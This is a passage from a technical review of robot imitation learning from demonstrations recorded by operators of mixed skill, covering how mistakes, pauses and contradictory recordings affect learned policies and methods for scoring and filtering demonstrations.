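The team then inferred a reward function from the demonstrations. Its values correlated strongly with progress (0.83 on average) and weakly with the performance scores (0.19). These correlations don't rule out a false goal such as shaking the jar. Progress rises through almost any successful attempt, so a reward that also rose would correlate with it even if it included a small bonus for shaking. The ten stops in an 84-second recording are more than eight seconds apart, so a short shake can fall between two of them. To learn why she shook the jar, someone would have to stop the replay at the shake and ask her.

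### Mistakes worth keeping

Deleting every detour would remove some of the most useful parts of a novice's recording. A trained robot will sometimes drop a jar, and an expert who never drops one doesn't show the robot how to pick it up again.

Rahmatizadeh and colleagues made an early case for keeping mistakes in the training data. One person used a mouse and keyboard to demonstrate two tasks in simulation, placing a box on a shelf and pushing a box into position. The recordings included missed grasps, drops, collisions with the shelf and repeated attempts. The researchers trained on all of them, even those that ended in failure. Their best network placed the box on the shelf in 100% of simulated trials and 80% of trials on a real robot. For the pushing task, it succeeded in 95% and 60%, respectively. When the real gripper missed the corner of the box, the robot tried again nearer the middle.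 But the researchers didn't train a policy on clean recordings alone, so they can't say how much the mistakes contributed.

In *Perfect Demo Makes Poor Teacher*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked skilled operators to demonstrate six precise tasks in two ways. In one set they worked fluently, and in the other they slowed down near contact, made small corrections and sometimes approached slightly off-centre before recovering. Policies trained on 100 fluent demonstrations per task succeeded in 44.4% of 90 trials, and those trained on the slower demonstrations in 56.7%. The standard error of that difference is about seven points, so this result alone is only suggestive. With a different base model, using the slower demonstrations raised success on the two hardest tasks from 10.0% to 36.7%.

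The extra time near the target explains only part of the gain. When Liu and colleagues weighted the final approach in the fluent recordings about as heavily in training as it was in the slower recordings, success reached only 48.9%. They attribute the rest of the gain to the slower recordings showing recoveries from a wider range of positions. On a plot, these recoveries would look much like a novice's alignments, so a filter that deleted all back-and-forth motion near a target could remove the movements most useful for training the policy.

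Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, collected recoveries while a partly trained policy was running. When the policy was about to fail, an operator took over, moved the robot back to a familiar earlier situation and then completed that step. Going back is usually easier to learn than the step itself because there are many acceptable places to return to. Each return also gives the robot another try. If a step works half the time and the tries are independent, at least one of three tries will succeed 87.5% of the time. With five hours of data, the resulting policy hung up a shirt in 78.3% of trials. An earlier system had reached 75.0% with about 89 hours of expert demonstrations, although it used a different robot and policy. In Hu and colleagues' own tests, their method also outperformed training on takeovers in which the operator mostly continued the task without first going back.

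Hu and colleagues trained on the operator's rescue but left out the policy's movements that led to it. A novice's recording, however, contains both the drop and the rescue, and behavioural cloning will copy both unless someone separates them. She may also make mistakes that a trained policy would not, such as dropping the jar because she pressed the wrong button. Her rescue may then start from a situation the robot rarely reaches.

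A demonstration in which someone recovers from a mistake can reveal their goal better than a clean one. The participant who missed the ice cream and started again showed that she wanted the topping to land on the ice cream, not just the jar to be moved and tipped. A learner that treated her recording as a single intended path could infer that she wanted the robot to make the trip twice.

Recoveries are scarce in large collections by trained operators. Hu and colleagues found them in only 3.68% of the recordings in a 1% sample of DROID. A team with novice recordings can therefore add useful examples by cutting out the mistake and keeping the recovery, by hand or with the automatic methods described in a later section. But none of these experiments tested novices' accidental recoveries separately, so the team should train with and without them before relying on the benefit.

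## How mixed-skill data change the learned policy

A laboratory with a few skilled operators and many beginners has to decide whether to pool their recordings. Adding beginners' recordings to the experts' can improve a policy, but replacing some of the experts' recordings with beginners' can make it worse. The outcome also depends on whether the policy can represent more than one action for the same situation, because operators of different skill often choose different actions.

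### How recordings contradict each other

In its simplest form, behavioural cloning looks for the policy $\pi$ that minimizes the average squared difference between the action it predicts in a state $s$ and the recorded action $a$:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \pi(s)-a\rVert^2.$$

For any one state, the mean of the recorded actions gives the smallest mean squared error. Suppose a bottle stands between the gripper and the box, and the gripper has to swing 10 centimetres to one side to clear it. One operator always passes on the left and another always passes on the right, in equal numbers of recordings. A policy that predicts "10 centimetres left" is right half the time and 20 centimetres off the other half, so its mean squared error is 200. A policy that predicts "straight ahead" is always 10 centimetres off, so its error is only 100. Training to minimize this error therefore produces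 the second policy, and the robot hits the bottle. If 70% of the recordings pass on the left, the prediction moves to 4 centimetres left, which is still too little to clear the bottle.

This problem can arise even when both operators are experts. Lack of skill makes it worse because a beginner also tends to vary between attempts, so her recordings may conflict with each other as well as with other people's.

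Pauses can also pair identical observations with different actions. Suppose a skilled operator lowers a mug into the box at 5 millimetres per time step without stopping, so her recording contains one observation of the mug at a certain height. A beginner stops at that height for two seconds to check her aim, then continues at the same speed. At 20 steps a second, her recording contains 40 observations with the action "stay" and one with "move down 5 millimetres". The mean movement over all 42 observations is about 0.24 millimetres per step, roughly a twentieth of the speed at which both people moved. The beginner's recording has far more influence on this mean because it contributes more time steps. The laboratory would need 39 skilled recordings for each beginner's recording to bring the mean up to half speed.

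A policy handles mixed-skill data better if it outputs several possible actions with a probability for each. It can then go left or right at the bottle. Above the box, it moves down with a probability of 2 in 42 at each step, so it waits one second on average, halfway between the two operators' waiting times. Predicting several steps at once also helps, because the policy can keep to one side of the bottle or get past a pause. When Zhao and colleagues had their policy predict 100 steps at once (two seconds of movement) instead of one, its average success rate rose from 1% to 44%. Longer sequences also give errors fewer chances to compound, so getting past pauses probably explains only part of that gain.

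### Variation in one person's recordings

A policy can have this difficulty even with data from a single operator. Zhao and colleagues tested this with two simulated tasks, passing a cube between two arms and inserting a peg into a socket in mid-air. Each task had 50 successful demonstrations by a person and 50 generated by a script.

During training, their method uses an extra network to compress each recorded action sequence into a "style variable". The policy receives this variable along with its observation, so it can learn how actions vary with style instead of averaging across recordings. When the robot runs, the researchers set the variable to zero, its average value.

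They then removed the style variable. Policies trained on scripted demonstrations did about as well as before, because the script was fully deterministic. For policies trained on human demonstrations, the success rate fell from 35.3% to 2%. The version without the style variable minimized absolute error, which favors the median action, rather than squared error, which favors the mean. That wouldn't prevent the collision with the bottle either, because if recordings are split evenly between left and right, every prediction between the two has the same absolute error.

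One person gave all the human demonstrations, so the experiment shows the effect of ordinary human variation, not of mixed skill. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the mid-air handover of a piece of tape happened in a slightly different place each time because the operator had nothing to line it up with. Pooling demonstrations from several operators adds to this variation.

### The robomimic experiment

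Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran the founding experiment on operator skill, reported in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, and released its data and code as robomimic. Six people controlled simulated arms with smartphones through RoboTurk. The researchers classed two as "better" (experienced), two as "okay" (adequate) and two as "worse" (inexperienced). Each person gave 50 demonstrations of a task, 300 in total. One proficient operator gave a separate set of 200.

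In the Square task, the robot picks up a square nut and places it over a rod, which requires precision. The inexperienced pair's recordings of this task averaged 357 time steps, almost twice the experienced pair's 185.

Mandlekar and colleagues trained six algorithms on each set. Three were forms of behavioural cloning: a plain version, a version with a recurrent network that retains information from recent observations, and a hierarchical version that first predicts a future state and then the actions to reach it. The other three used offline reinforcement learning, which also learns from recordings but uses a reward to estimate which actions lead to success. The table gives success rates on Square when the policies received exact object positions.

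| Algorithm | 200 demonstrations, one proficient operator | 300 demonstrations, six mixed operators |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 78.7% | 52.7% |
| Cloning with memory | 84.0% | 78.0% |
| Hierarchical cloning | 82.6% | 60.7% |
| IRIS (offline reinforcement learning) | 78.7% | 52.7% |
| BCQ (offline reinforcement learning) | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| CQL (offline reinforcement learning) | 5.3% | 0.7% |

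Plain cloning did 26 points worse with the mixed data, despite having 100 more demonstrations. Cloning with memory did only six points worse. Memory added about 5 points with one operator and 25 with six, as one would expect if memory helps a policy handle contradictory recordings.

The version with memory also outputs a mixture of possible actions. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single predicted action, the success rate fell substantially on the mixed datasets. On Transport, where two arms pass a hammer between them, the relative drop was 58%.

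Mixed-skill data can lower a policy's success rate even when the policy has memory and uses a mixture. On Transport, with camera images instead of exact positions, the version with memory succeeded in 72.0% of trials after training on proficient data and in 42.0% after training on mixed-skill data.

The datasets in these comparisons differ in more than skill. The proficient set comes from one person and the mixed set from six, so the mixed set would contain more contradictions even if all six were experts. On Square, the policies trained on mixed data also had 25 seconds per trial instead of 20, which favors them. All the scores are somewhat too high, because the researchers tested each policy repeatedly during training and reported its best result. Choosing the policy with the lowest prediction error on held-out recordings, or taking the last one, gave success rates 10% to 100% lower. The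 bottle example shows one way that choosing by prediction error can fail, since the policy with the lowest error hits the bottle.

### Offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning should suit mixed data because it can use rewards to distinguish actions to copy from actions to avoid, but it has not consistently beaten plain cloning. BCQ succeeded in 91.3% of trials on a cube-lifting task when it learned from data produced by partly trained robot policies, compared with 65.3% for cloning. But BCQ and CQL did much worse than cloning on human recordings of Square, even when the proficient operator made all the recordings.

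Mandlekar and colleagues made an easier test in which one experienced operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions. The robot put a can in the correct bin in one demonstration and threw it out of the workspace in the other. An algorithm that can use rewards should learn to put the can in the bin. BCQ succeeded in 44.7% of trials and CQL in 6.0%, while plain cloning, which ignores rewards, succeeded in 64.0%. IRIS did best at 75.3%, five points ahead of cloning with memory. Its lead suggests that combining rewards with some memory might help, but cloning with memory succeeds in almost every trial when it trains on 100 good demonstrations alone.

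These three algorithms date from 2019 and 2020 and received a reward only for completing the task, so the results do not rule out better methods. Still, the results show that a laboratory can't assume labelling successes and failures will make up for uneven demonstrations.

### Adding recordings or replacing them

People often summarize robomimic as showing that poor demonstrations harm a policy. The results for smaller groups of operators on Square are less simple.

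| Operators | Demonstrations | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced pair | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Adequate pair | 100 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Experienced pair | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Inexperienced and adequate | 200 | 28.7% | 55.3% |
| Inexperienced and experienced | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Adequate and experienced | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% |

Adding the inexperienced pair's 100 demonstrations to the experienced pair's lowered the success rate of plain cloning from 58.7% to 46.7%, but raised that of cloning with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%. Adding the adequate pair's demonstrations instead helped cloning with memory only slightly more. Each success rate is an average of only three training runs, so the standard error is about four points for the 12-point loss and about five for the 7-point gain.

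These additions double the amount of data but lower its average quality. The extra recordings raised the result from 66.0% to 73.3%, but this doesn't show that they were as good as more recordings from an expert. The version with memory reached 84.0% with 200 demonstrations from the proficient operator.

A fair test of quality changes only the share of demonstrations that comes from less skilled people. The number of demonstrations, the number of operators, the amount of training and the time limit for each policy should stay the same. If the question is how to spend a budget, recording hours should be equal instead of the number of demonstrations, because beginners take longer. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) compares policies trained on recordings made with and without software that assists the operator. One comparison uses equal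 numbers of attempts, so a higher success rate yields more usable data. The other uses equal numbers of successes to isolate the quality of each recording, and assisted recordings still produced more reliable policies.

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, compared robomimic's operators using datasets of equal size. They trained the version of cloning with memory on sets of 12 to 100 Square demonstrations from the experienced pair, the inexperienced pair, or both. Each trial ran for up to 200 seconds, and they recorded when the policy succeeded so they could apply different time limits to the same trials. The table gives the results with 100 demonstrations, averaged over 24 training runs.

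| Source of the 100 demonstrations | Success within 25 seconds | Success within 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced pair | 55% | 57% |
| Half from each pair | 38% | 47% |
| Inexperienced pair | 35% | 52% |

Replacing half of the experienced pair's demonstrations therefore cost 17 points at robomimic's usual limit of 25 seconds. (The rates are lower than in the original experiment partly because Guo and colleagues tested the final policy from each run rather than choosing the best.)

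But adding demonstrations from the inexperienced pair helped here too. Guo and colleagues used them to double sets of 12, 16, 32 and 40 demonstrations from experienced operators, and success rose each time. The small gain that Mandlekar and colleagues found for the version with memory was therefore probably real. Such additions don't always help, though. In the experiment described earlier, adding café visitors' recordings to expert data made four of six policies worse.

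### Slow policies and failed ones

The inexperienced pair's data look worse under a shorter time limit. Policies trained only on their recordings trailed those trained on the experienced pair's by 20 points within 25 seconds, but by only five within 100 seconds. Many of the policies that seemed to fail at 25 seconds were just slow. When both kinds of policy placed the nut in a single grasp, those trained on the inexperienced pair's data took 1.95 times as long from grasp to placement. The operators' own times differed by a similar factor, 1.74.

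Guo and colleagues measure the gap by how many demonstrations each pair would need for the same success rate. For success within 25 seconds on Square, the inexperienced pair needed 1.55 times as many, so about 62 of their demonstrations were equivalent to 40 from the experienced pair. For success within 100 seconds, the ratio fell to 1.11. On an easier task, moving a can between bins, the ratio fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so most of that gap came from failures that extra time did not fix.

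A longer time limit is reasonable if the robot doesn't need to work quickly, but it can hide an unintended slow pace that the policy learned from an inexperienced operator's difficulty with a phone. Even with 100 seconds allowed, policies trained on the inexperienced pair's data completed the Square task 26% less often per unit of running time.

An inexperienced operator's Square demonstration lasted 1.93 times as long as an experienced operator's, and the laboratory needs 1.55 of them to replace one experienced demonstration, so it pays for about three times as many hours. At the 25-second limit, replacing experienced operators therefore saves money only if the inexperienced ones earn less than a third as much per hour. When 40 recordings from the inexperienced pair were added to 40 from the experienced pair, they improved the set about as much as 18 more experienced recordings would have.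 For such additions to save money, inexperienced operators would have to earn less than about a quarter as much per hour. These figures count only recording time, so the cost of training or finding experts would make beginners more attractive.

### Why a mixture can do worse than expected

If every recording kept its value when a laboratory pooled it with others, the value of a mixed set would be a simple weighted average. Let $k$ be the number of inexperienced operators' demonstrations that replace one from an experienced operator, and let $p$ be their share of the set. The mixed set would then need

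$$k_{\text{mix}} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

times as many demonstrations as a set from the experienced pair alone. With $k = 1.55$ and an even split, this gives 1.22, so 49 mixed demonstrations should do the work of 40 experienced ones. In practice it took about 55. Guo and colleagues put the extra cost at 13%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 21%, and it stayed about the same at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds.

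At 100 seconds, training on the evenly mixed set of 100 recordings led to 47% success, compared with 52% for training on the inexperienced pair's recordings alone. A plausible reason is that different people demonstrated the task in contradictory ways. Low average quality can't explain the result, because half of the mixed recordings came from the better pair.

Even among experienced operators, policies trained on 40 demonstrations from one person did better on average than policies trained on 20 from each of two. If a pooled policy succeeded 30% of the time, this difference would put a single-operator policy at about 44%. A laboratory with only enough time for 40 recordings of such a task may do better with one good operator than two. But a single operator would show less variety, which matters more if the robot has to handle new objects or infer what different people want.

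Slow recordings contribute more time steps, as in the pause example, but their greater influence on training doesn't explain the extra drop in performance from mixing. In the evenly mixed Square sets, the inexperienced pair supplied half the recordings but 66% of the training sequences. When Guo and colleagues retrained the policies so that each recording came up equally often, the extra drop was 14%, compared with 15% under the usual method in the same experiment.

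Pauses explained little of the difference in length between the two pairs' recordings. After Guo and colleagues removed the steps in which the arm was almost still, the inexperienced pair's recordings were still 1.81 times as long as the experienced pair's. The inexperienced operators mostly moved more slowly throughout, and they had to grasp the nut again in 19 of 100 recordings, compared with 2 of 100 for the experienced pair.

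Differences in operators' speed can make the training data contradictory even when nobody pauses. If the gripper is in the same place in two recordings, and one operator moves it 6 millimetres in the next step while the other moves it 3, the policy is trained on two different actions for the same observation. Earlier work by Shi and colleagues attributes unstable training to such differences in pace. Guo and colleagues say their results are consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it directly.

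A policy with memory can partly infer the pace from the gripper's recent positions. But in Mandlekar and colleagues' experiments, adding gripper speed or joint measurements as direct inputs alongside exact object positions cut success by 49% to 88%. They suspect that the policy relied on unnecessary information.

The skill labels also hide differences between individuals. Guo and colleagues estimate that one inexperienced operator's recordings were worth less than half as much as an average experienced operator's. The other inexperienced operator's recordings were worth about 70% as much, slightly more than those of one of the "adequate" operators. These estimates use only three training runs per person, but they are a good reason to test operators individually before paying or excluding them based on experience.

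### Diffusion policies

The evidence so far suggests that the skill of the people who record the data affects how well diffusion policies perform, even though these policies might be less sensitive to mixed skill because they can represent several possible actions and predict them in sequences. It doesn't show whether mixing skill levels worsens performance further.

Guo and colleagues repeated part of their Square experiment with diffusion policies, using sets of 24 and 100 demonstrations and eight training runs. As before, allowing 100 seconds instead of 25 reduced the inexperienced pair's disadvantage, cutting the relative number of demonstrations they needed by about a third. The estimates of the extra penalty from mixing were positive, but their intervals included zero. Cloning with memory, trained on the same small sets, gave equally uncertain results, so the experiment was probably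 too small to detect a penalty of 13%.

The earlier experiment with different pictures of a robot hand also suggests that skill still matters, since its diffusion policies did better when trained on experts' recordings than on novices'. But the experiment did not mix the two groups' recordings.

On physical robots, the effect differs by task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that lower-quality demonstrations seemed to harm diffusion policies on a task called Figure-8. On a box-tucking task, however, the higher-quality demonstrations taught the robot a brittle strategy, and on a bookshelf task, quality was not the main limit on success. An expert may favor a quick method that works for her but that the policy can't reproduce reliably, so grading recordings by how skilful they look can be misleading.

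### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Researchers usually pretrain it on many tasks, then fine-tune it on a few good demonstrations of the target task. In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) pretrained three such models on 5,000 crowdsourced demonstrations of uneven quality, recorded in simulation. They then fine-tuned each model on 354 demonstrations covering 24 other tasks and tested it in 1,200 trials.

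| Model | Fine-tuning only | Pretraining on all demonstrations | Pretraining with quality labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8.8% | 57.4% | 58.0% |
| X-VLA | 6.2% | 25.8% | 27.8% |
| SmolVLA | 2.5% | 5.1% | 8.8% |

Pretraining on the uneven demonstrations worked much better than no extra pretraining. For the last column, Yan and colleagues gave each recording a quality label from 1 to 5, included it in the model's instruction during pretraining, and asked for quality 5 during fine-tuning and testing. This let the model learn from every recording without treating them all as equally good. The improvement from the labels was small for two models and uncertain for the third. When the researchers repeated the comparison with three training runs per model, the labels helped in six of the nine runs, made no difference in one and hurt in two.

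With the amount of data held fixed, pretraining on the best-scoring half of the recordings instead of a random half raised success by 5.8 points for X-VLA and 1.1 for SmolVLA. The paper doesn't report repeating this comparison with other training runs, so the differences, especially the smaller one, could be due to chance.

These results suggest that quality still matters somewhat when such a model has a large, uneven dataset and a small set of demonstrations for fine-tuning. But they don't measure the effect of operators' skill, because Yan and colleagues graded recordings rather than operators. Their score is the share of time steps from which the robot made measurable progress over the next ten frames, so a beginner who moves steadily can outscore an expert who backs away to recover from a bad grasp. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the score may undervalue recoveries and necessary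 preparation, both of which were useful for training in earlier experiments.

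## Measuring demonstrations and choosing which to keep

A laboratory can't easily tell by watching its recordings which ones will harm a policy. DROID's collectors marked all of its main demonstrations as successful. But Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) report in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* that the researchers who trained OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, greatly reduced DROID's weight in the training data because they found that it hurt performance. Nobody has established why, though one hypothesis is that the operators had too little supervision.

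Several automatic methods can help choose which demonstrations to keep. Some score demonstrations from the recordings alone, while others first train a policy and use its successes and failures.

### Action variance and state diversity

Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, describe a dataset by its action consistency (how alike the actions are in similar states) and its state diversity (how wide a range of states it covers). They measure consistency by grouping states that lie within a fixed distance of each other. Li and colleagues adapted the measure to use the $K$ most similar states instead:

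$$\text{ActionVariance}(\mathcal D)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal D}\Big(a-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{(\hat s,\hat a)\in NN(s,\mathcal D,K)}\hat a\Big)^2.$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the set of recorded state-action pairs, and $NN(s,\mathcal D,K)$ contains the $K$ pairs whose states are closest to $s$. For each recorded action, the formula squares the difference between that action and the average action in those $K$ pairs. The same calculation with states in place of actions gives state diversity.

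Suppose a practised operator and a novice each lower a mug into a box five times, and all the recordings pass through nearly the same point above the box. The practised operator's downward speeds there are 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 centimetres per second, with a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 0.004. The novice's speeds are 2, 0, −1, 3 and 1, because she stops once and moves back up once. Their mean is 1.0 and their variance is 2.0, which is 500 times as large. A policy that learns the mean from her recordings would descend at half the practised operator's speed.

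Li and colleagues compare states by the arm's position and ignore the camera images. If the mug stands on the left in one recording and on the right in another, the arm starts from the same posture and correctly moves in opposite directions, but the formula counts this as inconsistency. In their experiment, the objects started in similar positions for all three interfaces, so the error affected each interface equally. A laboratory that compares two operators should start the objects in the same positions for both and use the same $K$. Li and colleagues used 200 for their main demonstrator and 50 for the smaller sets from the user study, so the two groups of values are not directly comparable.

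Low action variance doesn't guarantee a good policy. In robomimic's Square task, Belkhale and colleagues found the lowest action variance in recordings by the two least skilled operators, but a policy trained on those recordings succeeded only 2% of the time. Slow movement may be one reason for the low variance. These operators took nearly twice as long as the experienced pair, and an action is usually a displacement per time step. Following the same path at half the speed halves every action and reduces the variance to a quarter.

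Pauses lower the variance too. When an operator holds the mug still for 40 time steps, those steps are each other's nearest neighbours and all have the action "stay", so they add almost nothing to the sum. A laboratory can correct for speed by dividing the standard deviation by the mean, which gives 3% for the practised operator above and 141% for the novice. It can also measure pauses separately and leave them out of the variance.

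Referring to the same work, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) point out in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* that more state diversity isn't always better either. An operator can cover many states just by dropping the mug in ten different places.

### Path length, jerk and the range between attempts

Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Matters*, tested ten measures of movement. Two of the most informative were the length of the gripper's path and its jerk, the rate at which its acceleration changes:

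$$L=\sum_t \lVert x_t-x_{t-1}\rVert, \qquad J=\sum_t \dddot{x}_t^{\,2},$$

where $x_t$ is the gripper's position. They also calculated both measures from the joint angles. The other six were total rotation, curvature, the effort of the motors, the distance from the joint limits, how freely the arm could move from its current posture, and how early an observer could infer the goal.

Sakr and colleagues judged demonstrations by the range of each measure across a person's set, not by the individual values, because a long path may be necessary to get around an obstacle. Someone whose paths are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres long has a range of 0.2 metres, while someone with paths of 1.0, 1.6 and 2.4 metres has a range of 1.4 metres. The researchers put the ranges on a common scale and used a clustering algorithm to divide the sets into two groups. They called the group with the smaller ranges consistent.

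The researchers then trained a separate model on each set and tested each one in simulation. In the first study, 24 people guided a robot arm by hand to press nine buttons on a tilted box. They did this three times on each of two days. In the second, 30 people guided an arm to carry a bottle under an obstacle from four starting places, before and after practice.

| Average score of the trained models | Consistent sets | Inconsistent sets |
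|---|---|---|
| Buttons, demonstrated positions | 76% | 24% |
| Buttons, new positions | 63% | 22% |
| Bottle, demonstrated positions | 79% | 25% |
| Bottle, new positions | 81% | 49% |

The button results are the stronger evidence because their score is the share of targets the robot reached without a collision. For the bottle, half of the possible score depends on low jerk, low acceleration and keeping the bottle upright. Jerk is also one of the measures used to sort the sets, so part of the association between the sorting and the bottle score comes from using jerk in both.

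The researchers also fitted regressions to see how well the ranges predicted the scores. For demonstrated positions, the regressions explained 70.2% of the variance between sets in the button study and 88.6% in the bottle study. For new positions, they explained 75.6% and 90.7%. The researchers call some of these figures accuracy in the abstract, but the figures measure how well a formula fits the data used to build it. The formula could also include squares and products of the measures. In the bottle study, the nine measures and their squares and products gave 54 possible terms for only 60 sets of demonstrations, so predictions for new operators would probably be worse.

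The gap between consistent and inconsistent demonstrations also depends on the learner. The main results come from a statistical model that can learn from a few demonstrations. When Sakr and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the bottle demonstrations, the consistent sets scored 84% and the inconsistent ones 70%, a gap of 14 points compared with 54 for the statistical model. At new positions, the scores were 26% and 22%. These low scores aren't surprising, since each diffusion model had only four demonstrations.

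These measures are most useful during collection, since software can calculate nearly all of them before any training. If someone's path lengths still vary widely after several attempts, a trainer can step in. The experiments used only hand guidance, so a team using another interface would need to find its own thresholds.

### Removing recordings that disagree with the rest

A filter has to evaluate individual recordings, not just an operator's whole set. Sojib and Begum (2024) built one in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations* to detect errors made by people with no robot experience. Twelve people used a phone to give 25 demonstrations of each of three simulated tasks, and five gave 20 demonstrations of each of two tasks on a real arm.

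The researchers distinguished novices who struggled with the controls but finished the task from novices who failed. An expert added a third kind of error by failing on purpose, for instance by picking up a spoon neatly and then throwing it on the table. When recordings of one kind replaced 20% of an expert's demonstrations of the Square task, the success rate of cloning with memory fell from 57% to 25% with the novices' struggles, 23% with their failures and 45% with the expert's deliberate errors.

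The filter, called BED, trains a policy and gives each recording $i$ a weight $w_i$ at the same time. In its basic form it solves

$$\min_{\theta,w}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,E_i(\theta)\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i=mN,\quad 0\le w_i\le 1,$$

where $N$ is the number of recordings, $E_i(\theta)$ is the policy's mean squared error on recording $i$, and $m$ is the share of recordings that the laboratory believes to be correct. Suppose three recordings have errors of 1, 1 and 5, and $m$ is two-thirds. The weights must add up to 2, and the cheapest way to spend them is to give the first two recordings 1 each and the third 0. The policy then fits the first two better, which widens the gap. The full method also penalizes recordings whose route through the task is far from the average route.

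Across the five tasks, BED failed to remove 8 of 104 struggles, 15 of 104 failures and 27 of 104 deliberate errors. When the errors were failures, removing the flagged recordings raised success on Square from 23% to 52%, close to the 57% reached with expert demonstrations alone. However, a single expert recorded the correct demonstrations for each task, so the filter may partly have learned to recognize that person's style. If novices recorded all the demonstrations, the correct ones would differ more from each other and be harder to separate from the mistakes.

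The laboratory also has to guess $m$. If it sets $m$ at 0.8 for 150 recordings and only 15 are bad, the method removes 30, including at least 15 good ones. Sojib and Begum also ran the method without this constraint on four mixtures of one task. It missed 6 of 150 bad recordings and discarded 10 of 450 good ones.

Even a bad recording may contain a good grasp or a useful recovery. Sojib, Ghattas and Begum (2025), in *Curating Non-Expert Demonstrations for Safer Imitation Learning*, therefore added a second stage that learns what each part of the task normally looks like and flags the segments that differ most from it. A team could use it to cut a fumbled grasp out of a recording and keep the rest. But a recovery is also unusual, so someone should check flagged segments before deleting them.

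### Scoring predictability and variety together

A set of recordings in which the robot always does the same thing has an action variance of zero, and it teaches a policy nothing about when to act differently. Hejna and colleagues avoid this by scoring recordings with mutual information, which measures how much knowing the state $S$ reveals about the action $A$:

$$I(S;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid S).$$

The entropy $H(A)$ measures how varied the actions are overall, and $H(A\mid S)$ measures how uncertain the action remains once the state is known. Suppose the mug is equally often on the left and on the right. If the operator always reaches toward it, her actions have one bit of entropy and no remaining uncertainty given the state, so the score is one bit. If she reaches toward the mug only 90% of the time, the score is about 0.53 bits. If she picks a side at random, or always reaches left, the score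 is zero.

The DemInf method has three steps. First, neural networks compress each state and each short sequence of actions into a few numbers. Next, an estimator uses the distances between nearest neighbours to calculate how much each state and the actions that follow it together add to the mutual information of the whole dataset. Finally, the software averages these contributions over each recording, and the laboratory drops the recordings with the lowest averages. Other estimators can need around a million samples, but this one works on the 50 to 300 demonstrations that a robotics laboratory typically has for a task.

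The scores separated high-quality from low-quality recordings much as expert annotators had. Training on the filtered data improved policies by 5–10% on robomimic and also helped on real robots, including with café visitors' recordings from RoboCrowd. The method needs no labels, but it assumes that every demonstration succeeded, so a smooth, predictable movement can score well even if it leaves the mug beside the box instead of in it.

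Mutual information is also lower when operators act on things the policy can't see, such as the block outside the camera's view in the Maniformer experiment. If the block is equally often on either side, reaching straight for it adds one bit to $H(A\mid S)$ at that moment, so a recording in which the operator first makes the robot look would score better. If no operator has the robot look first, every recording gets the low score and the ranking doesn't reveal the fault.

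### Using the robot's own trials

A demonstration can be smooth, successful and typical but still hard for the robot to copy. Chen and colleagues give the example of lifting a spoon by the edge of its bowl, which works for a person at the controls, but the spoon often slips when a policy tries it. Their method, Demo-SCORE, uses the policy's failures to identify such demonstrations.

The laboratory first trains a policy on all the demonstrations and saves several snapshots during training. It runs each snapshot on the robot and marks every trial as a success or a failure. It then trains small classifiers, each on the trials from one snapshot, to predict from the arm's position whether a trial will succeed. The laboratory keeps the classifier that best predicts the outcomes of trials from the last snapshot. This selection step prevents the classifier from memorizing the quirks of one set of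 trials. In simulation, policies averaged 94.4% success with this step and 88.5% without it.

The chosen classifier $q$ then scores each demonstration $\tau$ by averaging over its $T$ time steps:

$$\bar q(\tau)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} q(\text{success}\mid s_t).$$

The laboratory keeps the demonstration if its score is above the classifier's average prediction for the robot's own trials. Suppose the policy succeeds in nine of ten trials when it grasps the mug by the handle and in two of ten when it grasps the rim. The classifier predicts about 0.9 for positions typical of the handle grasp and about 0.2 for those typical of the rim grasp, so the threshold is about 0.55. The laboratory discards the demonstrations with a rim grasp, even though all of them succeeded.

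On the simulated Square task, the average success rate rose from 79.9% to 94.4%. Adding the robot's own successful trials to the training data, without filtering, raised it to 88.2%. Giving more weight to demonstrations that the policy predicted well left it at 79.2%. This last result is a reason to be cautious about filtering by prediction error, which can detect a novice's fumbling but may not detect an unreliable strategy if it is as easy to predict as a reliable one.

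The simulated data combined a skilled person's demonstrations with scripted ones, so they don't show how the method handles novices' errors. Filtering raised success rates by 15 to 40 percentage points on four real-robot tasks, where the human demonstrations used a mix of strategies. Chen and colleagues ran 30 test trials per policy, so the standard error of each difference is up to 13 points. The larger gains are therefore convincing, but the 15-point gain isn't.

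They also filtered a mix of the café visitors' jelly-bean recordings and expert ones. Filtering raised the average share of steps completed from 27% to 49%, and the policy finished the whole task in 20% of trials instead of none. In earlier tests by Mirchandani and colleagues, a policy trained only on expert demonstrations of this task completed 48.9% of the steps. The two groups ran their tests separately, but the similar figures suggest that filtering mostly undid the harm from the visitors' data. If a laboratory knows which recordings come from experts, training on those alone is worth trying first.

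The real-robot experiments used 100 to 125 trials to train and choose the classifier. In simulation, 80 trials were enough for 92.0% success. A team that tests its policy several times during training will already have many of these trials. Chen and colleagues also scored short chunks instead of whole demonstrations and got nearly the same result (93.4%). Scoring chunks is useful for long tasks with one bad step.

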